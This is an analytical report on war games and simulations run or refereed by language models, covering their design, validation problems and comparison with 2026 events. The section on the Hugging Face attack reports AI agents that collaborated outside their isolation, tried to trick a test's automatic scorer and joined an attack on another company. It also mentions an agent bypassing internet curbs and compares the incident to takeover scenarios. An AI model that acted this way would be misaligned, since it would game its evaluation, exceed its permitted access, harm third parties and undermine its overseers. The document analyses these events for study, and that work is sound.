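Finding a bias that language models share requires comparing them with something else. League and Dawson suggest human play, game-theoretic solutions to simple games, and historical cases, though the models may have been trained on accounts of how those ended. The SIGNAL experiment would be a good place to start because people have already played it 426 times. If models played it under the same rules, the difference in nuclear use would measure how far they depart from those players. The result would apply only to that game and to one version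 of each model, and companies sometimes update a model during a study. League and Dawson therefore recommend fixing the version or storing the model locally.

### Whose decisions the game studies

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as war games, because they see war games as a way to study human judgment under pressure. Human players bring professional knowledge and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview. Panda and Reddie argue that a game with only language models provides data about the models instead. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, also argues that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation. Its author instead gives a model strategic documents and lessons from human exercises, and uses it to explore specific crises, such as one over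 Taiwan in 2030.

League and Dawson reply that a war game does not need a human player. They would define it as a method for studying how decision-makers think, human or not. Their example is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who plays a strategy game against a grandmaster and aims for an endless stalemate instead of a win. They also expect teams of people and AI systems to increasingly make strategic decisions, in which case a game without the AI would leave out part of the decision-maker.

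The two sides agree on more than this suggests. League and Dawson accept that games played only by models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. Panda and Reddie accept that studying the models can be worthwhile. Much of the remaining disagreement is over what to call a "war game", and a broad definition doesn't make the results apply to more people. A game between two copies of GPT-5.2 is evidence about how GPT-5.2 behaves with the instructions it was given. It is evidence about a government only if that government uses the model, and even then officials might ignore its advice.

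An experiment can test whether officials would ignore a model's advice. Groups of officials could play the same crisis without a model, with one advising them, or with one instructed to look for ways to de-escalate. If the advice made no difference to their decisions, a hawkish model would matter much less than the headlines about Payne's study suggested. If it did, researchers would need to test the system the government actually uses, with its own instructions and documents, because Jensen and colleagues warn that it may behave differently from the models in their benchmark.

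## Open-ended simulations run and refereed by language models

In Payne's crisis games, the models had to pick from 30 moves, so no leader could propose a joint commission or bribe a general. Language models can also play without a fixed list of moves, using free adjudication with a language model as referee. Each player writes what it wants to do in ordinary prose, the referee writes what happens, and both texts go into a record that the players read before the next turn.

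### Snow Globe

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has built free software called Snow Globe for such games. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes its three kinds of agent. The "control" leads and adjudicates the game. Players state their moves and can have a persona, a short description of their character and aims. A team collects its members' answers, and its leader merges them into one. People can take any role except the team's, which only passes messages on.

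The state of the world is a list of text entries called the history. No variable tracks how many troops a country has left, so that number is recorded only if an entry states it. To get a move, the software sends a player model the history, the player's persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" To get a result, it prompts the referee model to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" covering the period that a turn represents, such as a month. The designer can hide information from players by giving them separate, incomplete histories.

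Real crises also include riots and accidents that no leader ordered. Hogan and Brennen simulate these by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the referee model's instructions. The referee's bad rulings usually repeat an earlier turn or make up plans that the players never proposed. Making up plans is the more serious fault, because players then face the consequences of decisions they didn't make. But a referee has to invent the results of the players' actions, since nobody has written them in advance.

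### One turn of a crisis

The following turn comes from one of their example games.

1. **Scenario.** Azuristan is a corrupt, Western-backed democracy, and its neighbour Crimsonia is an autocracy with a slightly larger army. Both have nuclear weapons. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan where most people are ethnically Crimsonian, declares independence, and its leaders ask to join Crimsonia.
2. **Personas.** Both leaders have instructions to avoid war at all costs. If possible, Azuristan's president should also preserve the country's sovereignty, and Crimsonia's premier should unify the Crimsonian people.
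3. **Moves.** Neither leader sees the other's plan. The president proposes talks, offers Tyriana infrastructure money and tax breaks, strengthens security on the border and starts a campaign for national unity. The premier backs Tyriana, suggests mediation and trade agreements, and plans to avoid provoking Azuristan with troop movements.
4. **Adjudication.** The referee model writes that both leaders carry out their plans. Then several of Tyriana's leaders unexpectedly defect to Azuristan, foreign governments threaten sanctions if the talks fail, and ethnic tensions flare up elsewhere in both countries.
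5. **Record.** The software adds the moves and the result to the history, and the next turn starts from there.

The referee's account never mentions the infrastructure money or the tax breaks, either of which might have explained the defections. So a reader can't tell whether the president won the leaders over or the referee added the defections to supply a surprise. If Azuristan kept the province, an analyst might credit its diplomacy for a result that came from three words in a prompt. To check, the designers could have the referee rule on the same plans 20 times with the offer of money and 20 times without it. If the leaders defected equally often, the offer wasn't the cause.

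Hogan and Brennen also varied the personas, running 20 games with each of three combinations. Each game lasted a single one-year turn. War broke out in one game between two "doves", four between a dovish Azuristan and a hawkish Crimsonia, and 14 between two "hawks". A gap as large as that between the first two results would arise by chance about a third of the time, but the third result is clearly different. They conclude that personalities can affect outcomes in such a game, which an earlier study with fixed options hadn't found.

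That seems right, but the hawks had instructions to pursue their aims even if this meant starting a war, so the result mainly shows that the models follow instructions. The one war between doves is more interesting because both leaders were trying to avoid it. Reading that run would show whether the leaders caused the war by mistake or the referee introduced it.

### Concordia's game master

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, Google DeepMind's software library for building simulations. The referee is called the game master, after the role in tabletop role-playing games. Agents say what they are trying to do, and the game master decides whether it works, resolves conflicts between their actions, updates the world and tells each agent what it can observe. Designers can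 set some facts that the game master cannot make up.

The designer can make a quantity such as money a "grounded variable", which the game master must track and check. If an agent tries to spend more money than it has, it learns that its action was invalid.

The design of Concordia's agents draws on three questions that the political scientists March and Olsen think guide human behaviour: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? The agents don't calculate which move brings the highest score. The software retrieves relevant memories for each decision, because an agent's whole past wouldn't fit into a prompt.

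Suppose an AI company with ten research teams writes that it will put eight on capability and five on safety testing. A game master that works only from a written history might miss the error and give the company 13 teams for a turn. If the number of teams is a grounded variable, the game master rejects the move. But no variable covers persuasion, so if the company then writes that its testers have convinced the regulator, the game master has to improvise the outcome.

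*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) presents this division of labour as an advantage because designers need to code only the mechanics critical to their research question. This works well if they know which mechanics are critical, but designers of games about transformative AI disagree about that.

### Games with human players

Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of a game about a zombie outbreak, played on the online platform Providence. Each team reads a briefing, negotiates with the others and writes its actions in free text. The results arrive as a feed of invented news articles.

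The writer, playing the United States, offered American states a $3 trillion stimulus if they accepted federal authority, and proposed a joint task force to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. The next headlines reported trouble over the stimulus and a new partnership with ASEAN. A turn later, the writer offered the African Union nearly the same deal as ASEAN, and it also accepted.

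Both offers may have deserved to succeed. But the writer had ended each one by stating its goal, and a language model might tend to grant whatever a player describes fluently. In a matrix game, the other players would have argued against each offer before it was judged. The platform's designers could test for this bias by submitting the same offer as one dull sentence and as a polished paragraph, many times each. The bias would matter a lot in a competitive game, because players would soon learn which phrases get moves granted.

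A few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, according to War Room (2026). Running the rules of traditional teaching games had taken so much effort that it interfered with learning. A fast but slightly unreliable referee makes sense in a class, because students can argue about doubtful rulings afterwards.

In-Q-Tel and the CIA used Snow Globe to study how intelligence officers work with AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two organizations' first joint game, held in April 2025. Six people worked with GPT-4o assistants, which had personas such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor", to work out a response to a geopolitical crisis.

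In a survey afterwards, the players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three quarters said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three quarters of six isn't a whole number. All respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but this measures their trust in it rather than its accuracy. Only one player, who had far more practice writing prompts than the others, asked the assistant for its sources.

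In earlier tests, Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Models in the nuclear crisis games, by contrast, had a reputation for being hawkish. A designer of simulated players therefore can't assume that language models are generally too hawkish and correct for it, but has to measure the bias of each model in each game.

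A language model can also play the enemy against human teams. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game that included NATO defence attachés. The institute wants an AI adversary whose actions reflect "unified national strategic intent over time". Such an opponent would be easier to learn from but perhaps too coherent, since real government ministries often work against one another.

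### Global 21

The US Naval War College tried language models for analysis, but not for refereeing, in Global 21, the largest war game in its history. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. Human adjudicators decided the outcomes with help from Virtual Wizard, simulation software that worked out whether forces could find and track certain ships. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (Center for International Maritime Security), describes the lessons from the game.

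Naval War College staff had already argued in War on the Rocks that more technology doesn't necessarily make a game more rigorous, and that models are worth using for adjudication where physics matters more than judgement. But the main use of a language-model referee is to rule on matters of judgement, such as whether ASEAN would accept an offer. No one can check such a ruling the way engineers can check a simulated radar against a real one.

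Analysts also fed data from the game into language models and MAGE, a tool from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and compared MAGE's findings with their own. (The organisers call these "super intelligence" tools, but they are existing software.) The tools were "better at describing the game than at judging what mattered within it". They could register an action but miss that events elsewhere, or an enemy response several turns later, made it important.

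Compton and colleagues blame this partly on their own records. Adjudicators used different names for the same ship when reporting the same engagement, and the record of one decision could be split across a slide, a spreadsheet and somebody's notes. Compton and colleagues recommend a common identifier for every unit and a time-stamped record linking each decision to its reasons and result. Snow Globe's history already attributes every entry to an agent, but its names can be inconsistent too. In the example turn, Crimsonia's premier calls the province "Tyria" halfway through his plan, and the referee copies the mistake.

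### Models as AI companies and lawmakers

Researchers have begun to use language-model agents to simulate AI governance. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents spend five rounds on each of four dilemmas about regulating AI. In every round, each agent proposes a legal rule, justifies it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. The winner gets 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote brings 5 points each.

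The title calls the trust between the agents emergent. The scoring discourages votes for others. If three or more agents all vote for themselves, they tie and get 5 points each, while an agent that switches its vote to a rival gives the rival 10 points and gets nothing. Repeated votes for others therefore need some explanation besides the points. That might be trust, but companies also train their models to be agreeable, and a model could vote for a well-written proposal without trusting anyone. Replacing the agents' names with new ones in every round would help test whether trust explains the votes, because an agent can't build trust with a rival it doesn't recognise.

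*Humans Are More Diverse* has language models play the companies in the AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with people. A fixed program calculates the results, so they can't be affected by a referee model's errors. The paper also tests whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better. Still, the result is a warning for open-ended simulations, where a referee model may have to keep track of the whole world and a fluent story can hide its mistakes.

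The models also differed from people in ways an average can hide. The table gives the percentage of risky moves in the first five rounds, then the percentage of players in each of the main groups the researchers found in the human data.

| Player | Risky moves | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
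| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 | 52 | 33 | 15 |
| People | 56 | 39 | 50 | 11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73 | 2 | 78 | 20 |

GPT-5.4-nano took almost exactly as many risks as people did, but with a different mix of strategies. The groups are only a rough sorting of the data, but GPT-5-nano's lack of variety is clear. A simulation with five copies of it would contain five nearly identical companies. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and treats it as a limit on what such simulations can show about society.

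The central design question in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) is how much behaviour to leave to the language models rather than fix by rules. The paper combines standard tests for computer simulations with checks that the language-model actors behave coherently.

### Emergence or recall

A pattern in a simulation may come from the language model's training text, even if no scenario, rule or referee prescribed it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that models may reproduce historical events from that text when the modeller wants the agents to generate them. This is easy to spot in League and Dawson's simulation, where France always invaded Russia in 1812.

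Simulations of AI races are harder to interpret, because no AI race has finished and the training data therefore contains no real outcome for a model to reproduce. But people have written a great deal about such races, and in these texts companies cut corners, spies steal model weights and governments react too late. When language-model agents do the same, they may be responding to one another or repeating plots from their training data.

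One way to separate these explanations could be to have Company A play against a script that keeps three teams on safety testing whatever happens. If A still cuts its own testing, mutual fear between the companies wasn't the cause.

*Humans Are More Diverse* makes a related comparison by presenting the same race through different stories, with the letters P and Q replacing the words for safe and unsafe moves. Changing the story shifted the model's choices by up to 17 percentage points when it answered at a single recorded point in the race, and by up to 34 points when its answers fed into later rounds. The feedback apparently amplified a small difference, as one would expect of an emergent effect. However, the model had failed a comprehension test for this version, and the differences disappeared when P and Q swapped meanings. The experiment is well designed, but its results are weak evidence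 about AI races.

An easier check is to change the names. Larooij and Törnberg describe WarAgent, a simulation of wars between countries, whose designers revealed the countries' identities and inserted false historical facts to see how the results changed. But changing the names may not be enough. A province whose ethnic majority wants to join a larger autocratic neighbour closely resembles Crimea in 2014, and a model could recognise that plot even if the name "Crimsonia" is new to it.

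A stronger test would make following the familiar story a losing strategy. The designer could tell the players that the company that does the most safety testing always finishes first, and check that they understand this. If they still cut testing, they are probably following the story. If they stop cutting it, their earlier behaviour was at least sensitive to incentives, though that wouldn't show that the behaviour arose from interaction.

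### Weak validation and the method's defenders

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represented people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking judges whether the behaviour was believable, and some used another language model as the judge. Most studies based their results on a single run.

Their best argument is that even careful studies often check the wrong thing. Researchers usually simulate social media to find out how a platform's design changes behaviour, but many check whether the posts read like human ones. Similarly, a simulated regulator may write perfect memos, but that isn't evidence of how quickly a real regulator would act.

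They also doubt that the method suits either of the usual ways to justify an agent-based model. One is to match a detailed model to data, which is very hard with language models. The other is to make the model so simple that anyone can see why it produces its result, as in Schelling's model of segregation along a street, but language models are too complex for that. They see some promise in using language models to study how shared stories and institutions shape behaviour, which simpler agents can't represent.

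The method's defenders accept much of this. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defines the goal as accurate, verifiable data that researchers could use as if it came from human subjects, and its argument rests on what the method could become. In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that the field's highest priority was working out when results carry over to real life. They ranked real-life tests as the strongest evidence, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and agreement with existing theory. A simulation that only helps researchers decide what to study next needs less evidence than one used to guide policy.

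This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the method outright. But it doesn't help explain a result, because a simulation can match the facts without its users knowing why.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the format of a prompt can greatly change the results of even a simple game. Language models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma using a persona with instructions to maximise their payoff, presented as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, with 30 runs per format. The same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

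A designer should at least try changing the prompts and using different models, since neither takes much work. Ye and colleagues would require more checks for stronger claims. By their standard, a simulation needs few checks to suggest that stolen model weights might start a war. A claim that theft causes war in an AI race needs tests of the personas, the agents' memory and the rules of interaction, and advice to a government needs the strictest tests.

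Comparing the agents with people, which League and Dawson also suggest, is the most expensive check. It can reveal, for example, that agents follow the crowd too readily, as in one simulation of Reddit that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, where an initial like or dislike influenced the agents more than it influenced people. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) distinguishes such replications of known results from simulations of new phenomena, which often have no human data to match. Transformative AI is new, but people can still play the same game. Designers could give human and language-model teams the same briefings and referee, then compare the full range of their moves as well as the averages.

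## How the AI games compare with each other and with events

The main games and simulations differ most in how much their designers fix before anyone plays.

| Game or simulation | Who plays | Ontology | Who adjudicates | Published runs | What can emerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early free-form role-plays | 3 to 70 people | Very loose | Facilitator | More than 30 events, few described | Almost anything players propose |
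| Intelligence Rising | Teams for two states and two companies | Medium: fixed technologies, free policy actions | Facilitator and dice | 43, summarised together | Theft, blocs, mergers, late attacks |
| AI 2027 exercise | 8 to 14 people, one as the AI | Loose, with a fixed start and pace | Facilitator | Over 30 in a short summary, plus a few players' accounts | Bargains, deception, wars |
| RAND's Day After exercises | 10 to 16 people, usually advising one government | Loose discussion, fixed events | Nobody | 4 to 10 in most single-scenario reports | Disagreements and shared requests |
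| Mathematical race models | Calculating or imitating companies and states | Very tight | Equations | Unlimited | Patterns among the listed strategies |
| Payne's nuclear crises | Two language models | Tight: 30 moves | Fixed rules | 21 | Escalation, bluffs, silence about accidents |
| Snow Globe | Language models, people or both | Very loose | Usually a language model | 60 in one example | Anything the players or referee write |

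A result can recur only in games whose design allows it. RAND's one-team exercises, for example, can't produce an arms race. The published runs are also a small share of those played. RAND's first report covered only six of the 52 Day After exercises that Girven had counted by then.

### Findings that recur

Cyber operations appear in nearly every game that allows attacks, mostly because the designers included them. The AI 2027 exercise starts just after a theft, two of RAND's scenarios contain large cyberattacks, and Intelligence Rising gives each team a cyber score. These games therefore provide little evidence that people racing to build AI will think of hacking. The best evidence is the thefts in the free-form role-plays, which had no cyber score.

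Governments are slow in nearly as many of the games, but Intelligence Rising, the AI 2027 exercise and RAND's Infinite Potential scenarios all assumed this to some degree.

The players' explanations are more useful than the slowness itself. In the games about Chinese propaganda, RAND found that the United States and its allies lacked ways to identify an attacker and respond together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes an attendee at a different simulation, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the crises in it. That claim is about the present, so an auditor could check it by asking government departments for their plans.

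There is less evidence for national blocs. Companies in Intelligence Rising usually sided with their home governments, and in one AI 2027 game Brazil wouldn't support China because it feared the United States. Most other designs had no players who could change sides.

The claim that companies need a push from government to cooperate has better support. Governments usually imposed cooperation in Intelligence Rising, and an American government led the pause in the AI 2027 game that the humans won easily. Han and colleagues' model and Gan's reach a similar conclusion, because a company that slows down alone risks losing the prize. Their results follow from equations, so a facilitator's pessimism can't explain them. But all of these games and models make coming first very valuable. If several companies could profit equally from the same technology, they would need much less of a push.

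### Findings that conflict

Players in three RAND games differed on how the United States should treat China. All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted to cooperate with Beijing against the rogue AI, while many players in Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage a Chinese system. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found players split between racing China and seeking an understanding with it. The three games had much the same format, so the scenario probably explains a lot of the difference between the first two. Reading only one of the reports could therefore give a misleading impression of how American officials would treat China.

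Results about openness also conflict. Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to know much more about advanced AI at home and abroad. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's capabilities take fewer safety precautions. The two findings could be reconciled if officials learn how close the race is and don't tell the companies. That secrecy would be hard to sustain, because a government that finds China close behind will probably tell its own companies to hurry. Designers could test this by telling only the government team how close the race is in half of their games and telling every team in the other half.

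A conflict like this is often easier to learn from than agreement because it draws attention to a particular difference in design. For example, the contrast between Payne's games and those of League and Dawson drew attention to the goals that players are given.

### How independent the games are

Many of the same people worked on these games, and many of the designers knew one another's ideas before they wrote their rules. According to the AI Futures Project, the reviewers of *AI 2027* included Matt Chessen, who co-wrote two of RAND's reports, and Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2013 race model with Armstrong and Bostrom. Reviewers didn't necessarily agree with the text, and they also included Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI. The first version of Intelligence Rising came out of the same Oxford institute as the 2013 model.

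The funding overlaps too. Smith and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn among the donors to their work. Tallinn also co-founded CSER, where Avin worked on Intelligence Rising. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and it paid for the propaganda games from its own resources. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that donors paid for particular results, but donors still affect which questions get studied. People who worry about an AI catastrophe are likely to fund games about one.

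The games also share sources. Sentient Futures adapted the AI 2027 exercise, and Gan took the main numbers for his model from the AI Futures Project. Language-model players were probably trained on much of the same literature.

A standard formula shows how quickly such overlap reduces the value of agreement. If the errors of *n* estimates all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the average of the estimates is as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, five games provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and 50 games provide slightly less than two would. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI games, but one game designed by people who expect slow progress, or by Chinese officials, would probably add more information than several new ones from the same circle.

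### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began communicating and helping one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, based on six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary under the same title, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

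Robot Insurgency comes closest to this. More than a year earlier, its players had faced AI agents that nobody controlled and that were attacking computers around the world. But the resemblance is only in the premise, because the designers had written those agents into the scenario. The game's agents were also silent and their motives unknown, whereas the real agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and investigators could read their reasoning.

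In the scenario, the committee learns who was responsible after a week. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, also a week after the attack. The match is a coincidence, since the designers chose when their second turn would start.

How OpenAI learned that it was responsible is a better test of what the players thought. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. RAND's players had said that the government would need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks, and in July the companies had that information.

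The AI 2027 exercise allowed for a misaligned AI, but hardly for hundreds of isolated agents starting to cooperate, because one person plays the AI and copies with the same instructions are therefore on the same side from the start. Intelligence Rising had no rule for such an event because it checks an advanced system's safety when a team deploys it. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The early race models also place the disaster after somebody has won the race.

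None of these designs gives a company separate departments either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. When one team plays a whole company, the game cannot easily show a warning that reaches one office but not the people who could stop the test.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators lists five things she got badly wrong at the start of the inquiry. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answers to their tasks. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. A game referee with her earlier expectations would probably have rejected that move as unrealistic.

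Cotra thinks that this incident, compared with earlier cases of AI cheating, is more than halfway to a full AI takeover. If so, the AI 2027 exercise looks quite prescient. One reader replied that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, which would make the resemblance much weaker. The inquiry can't settle this because it covered only one week and didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Whether the attack matches the exercise depends on an interpretation chosen after the event.

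### Pauses, an accord and a channel to Beijing

The table compares the year's main events with the games. "No place" means that a game's design had no actor or action that could produce the event.

| Event in 2026 | Shown in | Opposite in | No place in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack Hugging Face | Robot Insurgency, as a premise | – | Intelligence Rising's rules, early race models |
| AI companies pause some work | Some Intelligence Rising games | Race models, for a company acting alone | RAND's one-team exercises |
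| Rival company heads support a slower pace | Free-form role-plays, loosely | – | Race models without negotiation |
| Companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Intelligence Rising, in part | – | Most race models |
| The United States and China announce an AI channel | Robot Insurgency, as a request | – | Race models without negotiation |

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

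The pauses are compatible with the results of Intelligence Rising. Some teams in that game paused early on, though none waited over safety when they were about to deploy radically transformative AI, and OpenAI had not announced anything comparable to that technology. Each turn of the game covers two years, so it could barely represent the two-week pause in August, which would take up about 2 per cent of a turn. The pauses are weak evidence against models in which a company should never slow down alone, because they were short and followed a break-in that could have driven away OpenAI's customers, a risk those models leave out.

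On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Avin and colleagues saw the heads of rival laboratories form coalitions in their free-form games, while in Intelligence Rising cooperation usually needed a government. The September events could be read as matching either game. The company heads spoke first, but their firm commitment was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow anyone down.

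The government did become involved on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, which makes it a much milder intervention than the nationalisations in Intelligence Rising. It came 11 weeks after the attack, but none of the games had defined how long a response must take to count as slow.

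Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Robot Insurgency groups had asked for something similar, which doesn't count as predicting it. Players in Two Moonshots disagreed so much about China that almost any American policy would have resembled what some of them advised.

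### The grades for AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has checked its scenario against events more systematically than most game designers have. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it estimated that progress on quantitative measures was very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most descriptive predictions were on schedule.

At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 24 months between its publication and the start of the exercise would take about 37, moving the opening position from April 2027 to around May 2028. The nine months to superintelligence in Kwa's game would become 14. This is only a rough extrapolation from the 2025 results, because progress could later speed up or slow down.

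The grades are for the written forecast, not for anything that happened in the games. The project deserves credit for publishing predictions clear enough to be proved wrong. Nobody can grade "there are always cyberattacks" in the same way, because it leaves out who attacks whom, by when, and how much damage the attacks do.

### The companies' own exercises

AI companies also use such exercises, according to *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article from 9 October. It says that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planners assume that Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and then try to shut down AI quickly, but will run into difficulties.

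Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, calls OpenAI's exercises wargaming. OpenAI says that teams discuss and work through scenarios, and that it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. The exercises are war games by Perla's definition only if the teams' decisions change what happens next. They give voters and Congress a much larger part than most AI games, where the public is often just a stability score or a topic for the president's advisers.

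The same article describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The European exercise about FlowGPT had featured criminals with an AI model and then a second model that anyone could download. The campaign fits that premise fairly well, but it doesn't show whether ministers would respond as the players did.

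### Why a loose match is weak evidence

An event that matches a game supports it only if the event would have been less likely had the game been wrong. Suppose a good model of AI development gave a 95 per cent probability that AI would play a part in a serious cyberattack before the end of 2026, and a bad model gave 90 per cent. If the attack happened, someone who had thought the two models equally likely to be right would raise their confidence in the good one only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

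A more specific claim can distinguish between two models much better. If one model had given a 10 per cent chance that hundreds of isolated agents would cooperate to cheat on a test, and the other 1 per cent, the same person's confidence in the first model would have risen from 50 to 91 per cent when this happened. No AI game is known to have published such a claim before July 2026.

Designers who want to score a game should publish the following before the events:

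1. **The version:** the scenario, the rules and the date of the last run.
2. **The event:** a description precise enough for two strangers to agree on whether it happened, with a deadline.
3. **The condition:** what must happen first for the prediction to apply.
4. **The probability:** how likely the designers think the event is, and how often it occurred in their runs.
5. **The origin:** whether the scenario, a rule, the referee or the players produced it.
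6. **The gaps:** the actors and actions that the game can't represent.
7. **The comparison:** a forecast of the same event by people who haven't seen the game.

Many of the industry insiders in the Axios report expect a major event within six to 12 months. This forecast has a deadline, but it can't be scored without a definition of "major". A scorable version might be that, before 9 October 2027, an AI-related cyberattack will cut off banking, power or water for at least 100,000 people for a day.

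Designers could use a game to make a conditional prediction. In 15 of 20 runs, for example, a company might stop training its best model for at least two weeks within three months of its AI agents breaking into another firm. If the designers think their players are realistic, they might publish a 75 per cent probability that a real company would do the same. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecast would score 0.06 if the next such company paused training and 0.56 if it didn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way. A single good score could be luck, so the designers would need dozens of predictions on different subjects.

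If no company's agents ever break into another firm, the prediction should remain unscored. Otherwise, designers could claim success for a warning about an event that never had a chance to occur. They should also score the predictions that failed, and separately count the important events that the game did not allow for, because a game could get every listed prediction right and still miss hundreds of agents organising themselves inside a test.

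In the Intelligence Rising games with a treaty on AI development, at least one party usually cheated. The game's designers could now publish the probability that an outside auditor of the White House accord will find at least one signatory in serious breach by the end of 2027, and define what counts as serious. They should also say how they will treat the prediction if the auditors publish nothing, since silence would otherwise look like compliance.
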